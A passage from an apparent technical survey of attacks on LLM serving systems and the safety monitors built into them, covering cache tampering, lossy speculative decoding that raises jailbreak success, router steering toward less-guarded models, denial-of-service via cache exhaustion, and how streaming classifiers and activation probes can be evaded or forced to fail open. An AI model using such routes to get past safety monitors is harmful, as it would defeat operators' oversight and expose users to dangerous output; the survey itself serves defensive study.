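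vLLM confirmed this vulnerability in September 2026, five months after receiving the report it declined. vLLM and Sonar, an engine based on it, have since written patches that keep a separate record of each request's blocks and compare it with the table before use. The patches stopped every corruption tested, but the extra checks slow the engine.

### Direct write access to the cache

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, assumed an attacker who can read and overwrite the KV cache in storage or while it moves between pieces of hardware. They interrupted Qwen3 models that were explaining how to make espresso and replaced part of the cache with keys and values from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

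The model changed the subject in 64 of 324 configurations, sometimes immediately and sometimes after hundreds of tokens. This happened only when the researchers overwrote every layer. The settings they list imply 108 such configurations, so about 59% of them succeeded. In some other cases, the text became repetitive or incoherent. The experiment used only one pair of topics, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could plant a specific false claim.

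Tampering with the cache adds little for an attacker with this much access, because the cache can already reveal users' prompts and anyone who controls the engine can change the replies directly. The attack is more relevant when the cache leaves the engine, for example to be stored on a shared disk or sent to another machine for decode. Someone might gain access to that storage without controlling the engine, for instance through a flaw in cache software that lets an outsider run code there.

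### Checking blocks before reuse

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose storing a hash of each shared block's contents with the block. The engine computes the hash with SHA-256 when the block is full and again at every cache hit. If the two hashes differ, the engine discards the block and recomputes it. In their tests, this caught all 120 simulated bit flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. A flip that happens after the check but before the GPU reads the block can still cause damage, but the next check limits the damage to one batch.

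The checks did not measurably slow the engine in this test. It produced 13.80 tokens per second with them and 13.69 without, a difference within the noise. However, the engine handled one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share memory. With a GPU that has its own memory, the engine would have to copy each block of about 2.25 MiB to the main processor for checking. A cached prompt of 4,096 tokens fills 256 blocks, so each cache hit on such a prompt would require copying about 576 MiB. Computing the digest on the GPU would avoid this copying.

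A digest can show only that a block hasn't changed since the engine stored it. It doesn't stop HijackKV or the attack on stored reasoning, because the numbers are already misleading when the engine computes the digest. It also doesn't stop BlockJack, which leaves the blocks intact but directs a request to the wrong one.

An attacker who can write to both the block and its digest can replace them together. For a cache in outside storage, the operator would need a code computed with a key the attacker doesn't have. The code should also cover the block's lookup key, so the attacker can't substitute one valid block for another.

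## Experiments on speculative decoding, scheduling and routing under hostile inputs

A hostile request can do damage without altering stored data, because the serving layer's behavior depends on what requests contain and how long they run. A prompt's text affects how many drafted tokens the engine accepts and which model the router sends it to. The memory a request occupies affects how soon other tenants' requests can start.

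### Exact and lossy speculation

Speculative decoding with Leviathan and colleagues' acceptance rule is exact, since it preserves the target model's output distribution. A model that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time still refuses it 90% of the time. Lossy methods give up this guarantee in order to accept more drafted tokens. The simplest adds a constant ε to the acceptance probability:

min(1, p(x)/q(x) + ε),

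where p(x) is the target model's probability for the token and q(x) is the draft model's.

Suppose a harmful prompt has a 0.1 probability of getting a compliant opening from the target model and a 0.6 probability of getting one from the much smaller draft model. Under the exact rule, the engine accepts a drafted compliant opening with probability 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17, so 10% of replies start by complying. With ε = 0.3, the acceptance probability rises to 0.47, and 28% of replies start that way.

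Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect for six lossy methods in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). They tested the models on 200 jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its safety rules), 200 prompt injections (which hide an attacker's instructions in text the model is processing), and ordinary maths and programming problems. The attacker needed no special access and didn't have to know which acceptance rule the engine used.

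The table gives their relative scores as rounded percentages. The lossy results are averages over all six methods and a range of settings. Each cell lists the figure for Qwen3-8B first, then the one for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Setting | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Prompt injections that succeeded | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 11% / 9% | 18% / 17% | 93% / 82% |
| Exact speculation | 9% / 16% | 25% / 18% | 93% / 81% |
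| Lossy speculation | 26% / 34% | 42% / 36% | 90% / 79% |
| Lossy after an exact first token | 7% / 31% | 33% / 28% | 92% / 79% |
| Lossy after four exact tokens | 6% / 8% | 25% / 25% | 91% / 80% |

Lossy speculation lowered maths scores by about three percentage points and programming scores by five or six, but it more than doubled the success rate of jailbreaks. An operator who tested only for usefulness could easily miss that increase. Differences of a few points may be noise. Exact speculation should match the target model, yet its results differ by up to seven points, perhaps because of rounding.

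The lossy methods were also only about 3 to 4% faster on average than exact speculation on maths and programming, where extra speed would be most useful. They gained much more on the hostile prompts, where the speed-up over ordinary decoding rose from 1.05 to 1.49 times on Qwen and from 1.35 to 1.69 times on Llama.

Zhang and colleagues explain the uneven damage with a bound. Let dₜ be the largest possible difference between the lossy method's distribution and the target model's at token t, and sₜ the most that the choice of this token can change the expected score. The average score on a task then changes by at most

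d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ.

In the example above, the difference at the first token is 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18. If a compliant opening makes a harmful reply 90 percentage points more likely, this token alone can raise the rate of harmful replies by 0.18 × 90, or about 16 points. Both quantities were largest in the first few tokens for hostile prompts, while the tokens that mattered in maths and programming were spread more evenly through the reply.

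Their remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first few tokens and the lossy rule to the rest. In the best case, it reduced attack success by 92.4%, and it kept 99.8% of the speed-up. The averages in the table show a weaker effect for Llama, where protecting only the first token barely helped against jailbreaks. Protecting the first four brought the attack success rate back to that of the target model and hardly affected speed.

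An attacker who knows about SecureSD could try to delay the harmful part of the reply until after the protected tokens. The researchers tested this with prompt injections that first made the model repeat the user's question. With 12 protected tokens, 60.5% of these attacks on Qwen failed, compared with 41.5% under lossy speculation alone and 62.5% for the target model.

Exact speculation avoids the problem without requiring operators to choose how many tokens to protect. vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM support both exact and lossy acceptance, so operators have to check which rule is in use.

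### Prompts that make drafts fail

Exact speculation protects the content of a reply but not its speed. If the engine accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8 and drafts four at a time, it produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 = 3.36 tokens per step.

If a hostile prompt lowers the acceptance probability to 0.3, this falls to

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + 0.0081 = 1.43 tokens.

The target model then has to run 2.4 times as often to write the same text. If each draft step takes a tenth as long as a target step, the speed-up falls from 3.36/1.4 = 2.40 to 1.43/1.4 = 1.02, so speculation saves almost no time.

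Three studies from 2026 searched for short strings that have this effect when added to a prompt: *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues), *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis), and *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues), whose attack is called ADSD. An attacker could put such a string in a news article that a summarizing service will process, and the service would then pay for the extra GPU time.

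All three attacks require a copy of the target model to find the string, but the attacker can then submit it as ordinary text. The attacks also require some access to the draft model or its proposals.

| Attack | Target models | Access to the drafting method | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistletoe | Vicuna, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Its proposed tokens | Speed-up 48–52% lower on average, depending on the task |
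| Speedbump-P | Vicuna, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Its proposed tokens | Speed-up 12–37% lower on average on the larger model, depending on the task |
| ADSD | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Its full probabilities | 62% more time per answer, 36% fewer tokens per second |
| ADSD | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Its full probabilities | 27% fewer tokens per second |
| ADSD | A Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, using EAGLE-3 | Its full probabilities | 77% fewer tokens per second |

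EAGLE-3 drafts tokens from the target model's internal state, which normally makes its guesses very accurate, so an attack can take away more of its speed. In the strongest Speedbump result, on news summaries, EAGLE-3's output fell from 5.68 to 1.77 tokens per run of the target model. With random sampling, some strings made speculation slower than ordinary decoding.

Mistletoe's speed figures are harder to interpret. Tokens per run fell by only 27 to 29%, and the speed-up should fall by roughly the same share, as Jones and colleagues found for their attack. In one Mistletoe test, the speed-up dropped from 3.39 to 1.46 while tokens per run dropped only from 2.51 to 2.32. A speed-up of 3.39 also shouldn't be possible with 2.51 tokens per run, unless the software used for comparison was unusually slow. The fall in tokens per run is probably a better measure of the attack's own effect.

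These attacks are most dangerous if the replies still look normal, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Sun and colleagues state that Mistletoe preserves output quality, but in their test of the attack's components, the output's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 2.5 to 49.2. ADSD reduced maths accuracy only from 82.1% to 80.2%, but when Wang and colleagues used the same string on programming problems, the share solved fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, and summaries lost most of their overlap with the reference texts.

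Jones and colleagues tested this trade-off by penalizing strings that changed the target model's behaviour. In nearly all configurations, the strongest penalty recovered 70 to 93% of the lost accuracy but removed 66 to 95% of the attack's effect on tokens per run. Most of the slowdown had come from making the target model write something unusual. The exception was a separate draft model that reads the string itself, which the attack could mislead without changing the reply as much.

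An attacker also has to know or guess the target model. Strings that Speedbump-P found for one size of Vicuna kept only 12 to 43% of their effect on the other size. They kept more of their effect when the drafting method changed but the target model stayed the same. Applications built on popular open models are therefore more exposed than closed services.

An attacker can at most remove the speed-up and leave the small overhead of drafting. The effect on other tenants is less clear, because Jones and colleagues served one request at a time. In a shared batch, checking tokens that the engine then rejects would use computing time that other requests need. But speculation also saves less time in a large batch, so an attacker would have less of a speed-up to remove.

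None of the three studies tested a defence. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of accepted tokens and turning speculation off when that share falls sharply. This would prevent the engine from wasting more work on drafts, but it would not protect the first request or preserve the speed-up. Filtering prompts by perplexity is less promising because ADSD's string is only five tokens long and barely changes the perplexity of a long prompt.

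### Filling the shared cache memory

Other attacks try to overload a service with prompts that produce extremely long replies. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that continuous batching makes these attacks less effective. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one L40S GPU and made 50 to 75% of requests hostile. Ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

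A long reply occupies only one place in the batch. If memory is plentiful and the server is not overloaded, a hostile request adds an average wait of at most its prefill time divided by the number of places in the batch. For a prefill of 160 milliseconds and 16 places, the limit is 10 milliseconds, however long the reply becomes.

The protection fails when the KV cache runs out of memory. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits, even one that would fit. Evicting running requests and recomputing them later also takes GPU time from all users.

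Wang and colleagues built an attack that aims for this state. The attacker is an ordinary customer who estimates how full the cache is from the gaps between tokens in the replies they receive, then sends enough work to keep it full. These estimates require prior measurements from a similar server. The table gives the average time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are two earlier attacks that use prompts that require heavy computation but don't monitor the cache.

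| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Deliberate memory exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Memory exhaustion also slowed replies that had already started. On Qwen3-8B, the average time per token rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds. At the token prices the researchers assumed, each attack in the last column cost less than a dollar.

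The table also shows exceptions to the claim that compute-heavy prompts are harmless. In some of these tests, the two earlier attacks caused long delays and hundreds or thousands of evictions, so they apparently filled the memory by accident. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack did more harm than the plain-text version of the new attack. Continuous batching therefore protects other users only while there is free memory.

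The delay depends on the server and its other users' activity. The average wait on Qwen3-8B under attack fell from 11.05 seconds to 2.57 when ordinary users had longer conversations. Spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delays from an attack of the same strength, and eight GPUs left enough memory to neutralize it. Busy periods help the attacker because ordinary users' requests have already filled part of the cache.

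Wang and colleagues assess the main defences by argument, without measuring them:

- **Quotas on cache memory** stop a customer from filling the cache alone, provided the quota covers all of that customer's accounts and is below the level at which queues form.
- **Output caps** keep each reply from accumulating the cache memory that the attack needs.
- **Fair queuing**, or letting smaller requests pass one that doesn't fit, removes most of the blocking in the queue. It doesn't free the memory held by running requests, so replies in progress can still slow down. Strict fairness can also starve honest customers who send long documents.
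- **Per-account limits** on request rates or simultaneous requests slow one account but not an attacker who uses several.

The strongest of these defenses is probably the memory quota, because it limits the resource that runs out. But if each customer may use a tenth of the cache, ten customers working together can still fill it, and so can one person whom the operator mistakes for ten. A lower quota makes this harder but leaves less room for honest customers with long prompts. Output caps similarly restrict anyone who needs long replies.

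Hiding the signal that the attacker monitors is a weaker defense. A provider could delay streamed tokens so that their timing no longer reveals how full the cache is, but the attacker could still send requests blindly, at a higher cost. Perplexity filters would miss the plain-text version of the attack because its prompts read like ordinary requests.

### Steering the router

Many routers choose between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. They score each query by how difficult it seems, or by how much the stronger model would help, and send it to the stronger model if the score exceeds a threshold. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can raise this score by putting a short, meaningless string in front of a query.

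Researchers tested four open-source routers, each set to send about half of all queries to the stronger model. With full access to a router, they searched for strings that would send any query to the stronger model when added to it. The strings redirected 73 to 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weaker model, depending on the router and the task, and moved none from the stronger model to the weaker one. Strings found on one router also worked on others, including commercial ones. Telling the router to treat a query as difficult did not work well.

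The stronger model's answers remained useful despite the added string. In one set of tests, redirecting maths problems to it raised accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%. A customer could use the attack to get better answers than they had paid for, at the application developer's expense. If the stronger model costs ten times as much as the weaker one, sending it every query instead of half of them raises the developer's bill by 82%.

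Filtering out strings with high perplexity stopped the basic attack, but the researchers then found strings that read more naturally and still worked. They also suggest looking for users whose queries go to the stronger model unusually often, which could catch heavy use by one account but would also flag honest customers who ask difficult questions.

An attacker can also steer queries towards the weaker model. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same four routers to raise costs, lower the quality of answers or get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Attacks meant to raise costs worked best. Against a router built from a language model, they succeeded every time on nearly all the benchmarks.

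For the first two goals, the study usually assumes that the attacker can intercept other users' queries and add text to them. An attacker with that access could do more direct harm, for example by changing the question. The third goal is more realistic because the attacker writes the harmful request and doesn't need access to other users' queries.

Of 250 harmful prompts, 10.4% succeeded against GPT-4o, the stronger model, and 76% against Mixtral-8x7B, the weaker one. If a router sent a random half of these prompts to each model, about 43% would succeed. An attacker who could steer all of them to Mixtral by adding text would raise this to 76%, assuming the added text didn't affect the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report that GPT-5 users could get harmful requests sent to a faster and less secure model by adding a short phrase.

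Their defence, RerouteGuard, checks each query before it reaches the router. It compares the query with several known normal ones, classifies each pair as similar or different, and takes a majority vote. It detected 99 to 100% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a false-positive rate of 2.5% would mean about 25 normal queries flagged for every attack. RerouteGuard may also detect fewer attacks when attackers design their text to evade it, as happened with perplexity filters.

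Steering becomes more serious when a router also enforces safety rules, for example by sending risky requests to a model with stricter safeguards, because a routing mistake can then remove the protection altogether rather than just waste money or produce a worse answer. This is an inference, since the routers in both studies chose models by difficulty or expected quality, not by risk. Shafran and colleagues suggest that steering could help harmful content avoid the right classifier, but they leave testing this to future work.

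The test with harmful prompts shows that the danger exists even when the router isn't called a safety control, because any router that chooses between models with different safeguards affects which requests succeed. Operators can reduce this effect by applying the same safety checks whichever model answers, so that a user can't get weaker checks by steering the router.

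## Experiments on safety monitors built into the serving layer

An operator who applies the same safety checks to every model still has to decide where to run them. A check can run before prefill, on the model's internal activations, on the output as it streams, or after the reply is complete. Earlier checks can prevent more harm, but they are based on less information.

### Where a check can sit

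Suppose a prompt looks harmless but the reply turns dangerous in its third sentence. A check before prefill covers only the prompt, so it would probably let the request through. A check after the reply covers the dangerous sentence, but as *PGuard* (2026) points out, it can't prevent harm from text the user has already seen. The server could hold the reply until the check is done, but a 160-token reply at 40 tokens per second would then take four seconds to appear.

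| Position | What the check can use | What it can stop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before prefill | The prompt | The whole request, before the model spends any computing time on it | The length of the check |
| Internal activations | The model's state for the prompt and the reply so far | The request during prefill, or the reply within a token or a few | Very small for a simple activation probe |
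| Output stream | The text of the prompt and the reply so far | The rest of the reply | None, unless the server holds text until the check is done |
| After the reply | The complete exchange | Only later requests, if the reply was streamed | None for a streamed reply |

*FreoStream* (2026) notes that a check on the output stream also has to work without the tokens the model has yet to generate. An activation probe has the same limitation, but it can sometimes detect a problem before the model has written anything. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained a probe on GPT-2's internal state to recognize toxic comments. When the prompt was an insult, the probe flagged it during prefill, and generation stopped after a single line break. This was only a demonstration of the method, and the probe classified just 74 to 78% of test comments correctly.

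### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has combined several of these positions in one system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The company's earlier design had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request across a harmless text, or by having the model use innocent code words. A reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless to a classifier without access to the prompt that defines the term. These attacks also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%.

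An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the exchange so far each time the model produces another batch of tokens. Caching the earlier text limits the computation these repeated checks need.

Anthropic tested each version by offering maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table gives compute use relative to the earlier design.

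| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in the last row is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the original and all attempts were independent, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The protected model, the rewards and half of the questions also changed between tests. The final system's refusal rate is lower than the original's but slightly higher than those of the two intermediate versions.

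Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. No attack on this system or on the version with two exchange classifiers answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. However, experts outside the reward programme later found universal attacks on the two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A reward programme's failure to find a universal attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

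**How the activation probe works.** When the model processes token t, it computes a list of activations aₜ across all its layers. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher score zₜ means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The activations already exist, so the probe costs almost nothing. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

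Training the probe is harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm on the opening. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a training weight proportional to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. In a reply with two positions whose averaged scores are −3 and 3, the weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. This makes the penalty for scoring the opening as harmless almost zero, while a confident false alarm still gets a large penalty.

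The probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. It did almost as well as a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

The paper's largest saving in computation came from a system that sent exchanges to the classifier only when the probe's score was high. It stopped more of the recorded attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The classifier accounts for nearly all the computation, so it must have done only about 1% of its usual work. But recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so this is weaker evidence than the red-team results.

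In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The 40-fold and 100-fold reductions have different baselines because the 40-fold comparison used an older exchange classifier that required more compute.

### The arithmetic of cascades and false alarms

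If the first stage of a cascade costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share f of requests reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Suppose the first stage of a monitor uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and the second uses 20%. If 5% of requests reach the second stage, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%, compared with 20% for running the second stage on every request. Most of that 1.1% depends on how many requests the first stage passes on, so a news event that prompts many innocent questions about chemical weapons could raise the total sharply. If half of all requests reached the second stage, the total would be 10.1%.

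The first stage also limits what the cascade can catch. If it forwards 98% of attacks to the second stage, and the second stage detects 95% of those, the cascade stops 93.1% of attacks. Operators therefore make the first stage oversensitive and rely on the second to remove the false alarms.

Even a low false-positive rate affects many people. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparisons so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of ten million harmless requests, it would interrupt 10,000 of them. If it also caught 95 of 100 harmful requests, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Stopping one reply on such evidence may be reasonable, but automatically closing the account would punish about 100 innocent users for every guilty one.

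### Checking a reply as it streams

A streaming check can run while the model produces the next token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe its speed with the ratio

ρ = time for one check / time between tokens.

If a check takes 6 milliseconds and a new token appears every 10, the ratio of check time to token interval, ρ, is 0.6. The result arrives before the next token is ready, so the server can stop the next token from reaching the user. The token that triggered the alarm may already be on the screen, unless the server holds each token until its check is done. If ρ is above 1, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 further tokens reach the user, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up. For example, if ρ is 2.5, about two further tokens would reach the user.

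Kavumba and colleagues timed seven versions of their monitor, StreamGuard, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each check took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. The ratio of checking time to generation time was 0.24 to 0.97 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.02 to 0.10 for one with 70 billion, so a small monitor can easily keep up with a large model.

These are averages from simple software, not from a production engine. At a ratio of 0.97, a check that takes 4% longer than usual is late. If speculative decoding doubled the model's speed and the monitor's speed stayed the same, a ratio of 0.6 would become 1.2. Batching also adds work for the monitor. With 64 replies in progress at about 100 tokens per second each, it would have to make about 6,400 checks per second, while the fastest version made 420 per second, running them one at a time. A monitor can also process requests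 in batches, but the study doesn't report how fast it would be if it did.

StreamGuard tries to predict how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. For each partial reply in the training data, the researchers had four models write four continuations each, and another safety model scored them. The average score became the training target. If 12 of the 16 continuations were clearly harmful and the others harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far contained nothing objectionable.

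In a test on 813 unsafe replies, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an existing monitor of the same size, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. The unsafe sentence came first in 91% of these replies, so the test provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful later. StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of harmless replies chosen because they resembled harmful ones. Training on the most harmful continuation instead of the average raised timely alarms to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms to 6.8%.

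*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead of tokens. The server holds each sentence until the monitor clears it, while the model writes the next one. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. For an average reply of 16 short sentences, pausing the model during every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token sentence, so each check finishes before the next sentence does. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes sentences faster than the monitor can check them, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

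Yu and colleagues calculated these delays from simulated traces, and the figures are for the end of the reply. The start is also delayed, because the user has to wait for the first sentence to be complete. At 40 tokens per second, the first words would appear about a quarter of a second later than without the monitor.

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe ones. The test cases were harder than ordinary traffic, so the false-alarm rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. Still, an operator could not accept a rate near 7% in normal use.

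Checking a reply repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, because each check can be wrong. If each of 16 checks had an independent false-positive rate of 0.5%, 1 − 0.995¹⁶ = 7.7% of safe replies would trigger at least one alarm. Averaging over several tokens, as Anthropic's probe does, reduces this problem. StreamGuard instead required two alarms in a row, so at least one more token may reach the user before the server reacts.

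Streaming monitors can also use the model's internal activations. *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) checks each token before release and chooses which of the model's layers to use based on the text so far. The monitor has only 16 million trainable parameters, but it needs access to the model's internal state, which fast serving engines don't readily provide.

### Why fast engines hide the model's internal state

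With continuous batching, a request's rows in the batch can change at every step. Suppose that in one step rows 1 to 3 belong to Alice's prompt, row 4 to Bob's reply and row 5 to Carol's reply. If Bob's reply then ends and Alice's request needs only one row, Carol's reply moves to row 2. A monitor that didn't keep track of which rows belong to which request could stop the wrong person's reply.

Engines also record the sequence of GPU operations in advance, as a CUDA graph, and replay it without involving the CPU, so monitoring code written in Python doesn't run during the replay. FlashAttention, the usual way to compute attention, discards the attention scores as it goes, so they never reach the GPU's main memory. Any memory a monitor uses leaves less for the KV cache.

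A monitor can also read the wrong numbers without causing an error. In Llama-type models, vLLM postpones one of the additions in each layer to save time. Khatri found that, as a result, the obvious way to read a layer's output gives only part of the state the probe was trained on. Undercurrent does the missing addition and stops with an error if it encounters an unfamiliar format.

Several systems released in 2026 provide access to a model's internal states. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which adds a copying operation to the recorded graph. The GPU copies the chosen data into a reserved area, and a separate process moves it to the main processor while the model continues running. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that can either read internal states or change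 them to steer the model. Its November 2026 version also works within recorded graphs. OrigaMI (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) builds monitoring programs into the graph and lets the operator switch them on and off without restarting the server. Undercurrent attaches ordinary Python code, so the operator must turn recorded graphs off to use it on vLLM.

| Tool | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
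| DMI-Lib | Stored requests on one H100 GPU | 0.4–6.8% |
| DMI-Lib | Live requests to vLLM at moderate load | About 6% |
| OrigaMI | Nine monitoring or steering programs, each run alone on vLLM | 1.84% lower throughput on average |
| vLLM Hook, earlier version | One request per second | Time to first token 10 to 15 times as long |
| Undercurrent | GPT-2 on a laptop processor | Too small to distinguish from noise |

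Each tool's own developers made these measurements, except that DMI-Lib's developers measured the earlier version of vLLM Hook, a competing tool. Ko and colleagues describe the new version's overhead as small but give no figure. On the laptop, eight inline probes in Undercurrent added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on GPUs, where the same work would take up a larger share of each step. If the probes took as long on a server with a seven-millisecond step, they would add 18%.

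The overhead also depends on the monitor. Blum and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into a large set of more interpretable features, reduced throughput by up to 29.9% when applied to five layers. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of them took up 11.5 GB on each GPU.

Prefix caching creates another difficulty because a probe has no new activations to read for cached tokens. The cached keys and values may also reflect changes that a steering program made to the model's state during the original request. OrigaMI can't yet apply different programs to requests that share a cached prefix.

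### When the check is slow or unavailable

An operator who runs a check before releasing text has to decide how long to wait for it. Undercurrent lets the operator set a time limit and choose whether, once it expires, generation continues without the check (failing open) or the server stops the request (failing closed).

If a service receives ten million requests a day and its check is down for five minutes, about 35,000 requests arrive during the outage. Failing open leaves them all unchecked, so an attacker who can overload the check can bypass it. If the service fails closed instead, it refuses them all, and the same attacker can shut it down. Khatri recommends failing open for monitors of quality and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than an interrupted reply. An operator could also fall back to a less capable model until the check recovers.

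The time limit also affects other tenants, because vLLM stalls the entire batch while it waits for one request's probe. With a limit of 250 milliseconds, one slow check could delay 64 users by that long. Aborting a request isn't immediate because vLLM finishes scheduling a step before it checks for aborted requests, so the request usually produces at least one more token.

A monitor can avoid these delays by running asynchronously, reading from a queue while generation continues. But it may then raise an alarm too late, and the operator has to choose whether to drop data or slow generation when the queue fills up. Khatri tested both options with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per token. When Undercurrent dropped data, generation did not slow down, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 tokens. When generation was paused to let the queue drain, the probe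 processed all of them, but throughput fell by 53%. DMI-Lib offers the same choice.

A circuit breaker keeps a server from repeatedly waiting for a safety check that no longer works. After a set number of failures, the breaker stops using the check in the normal way. Setting this threshold low can disable the check after a brief fault, but raising it prolongs the delays. Undercurrent counts failures across all requests, so one tenant's unusual requests could change how the server checks everyone's.

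After five failures in a row, Undercurrent's breaker returns the probe to a basic mode in which the server waits for the probe to finish, however long it takes. By that description, a probe that hangs could still block generation, and the operator's choice to fail open or closed would no longer apply.

The term "circuit breaker" also refers to a training method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It changes the model's weights to disrupt internal states associated with harmful output, so the protection remains in place if a monitoring service goes down. A circuit breaker in the serving layer does not change the weights, and an operator can adjust or remove it within minutes.

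### Dependence on the server

A monitor inside the engine stops when the engine crashes, and an intruder who controls the server can switch it off or falsify its results. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could also act as jailbreaks, letting harmful requests through however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the complete path of a request, not just the classifier.

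Monitors can also interfere with one another. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need strict memory separation between the programs it runs, which OrigaMI doesn't enforce. A model update can make an activation probe less accurate, because the new model may represent the same ideas differently.

Khatri advises against relying on a probe alone and suggests adding a classifier that reads the final text. Running that classifier on a separate machine would protect it from a crash or break-in on the main server. But if the connection between the machines failed, the operator would again have to choose between releasing unchecked text and refusing requests.

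## Measurements of commercial services: cache audits and encrypted traffic

Most of the experiments so far ran on servers that the researchers controlled. Customers of a commercial service can't inspect its cache settings, so they have to infer them from response times and the token counts on their bills. People without an account may still be able to observe the encrypted traffic between the service and its users.

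### The 2024 audit of shared caches

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 commercial providers shared cached prompts between users, using measurements made in September and October 2024. Response times depend on network delays and other customers' load as well as caching, so a few fast responses would not have shown that a prompt was cached.

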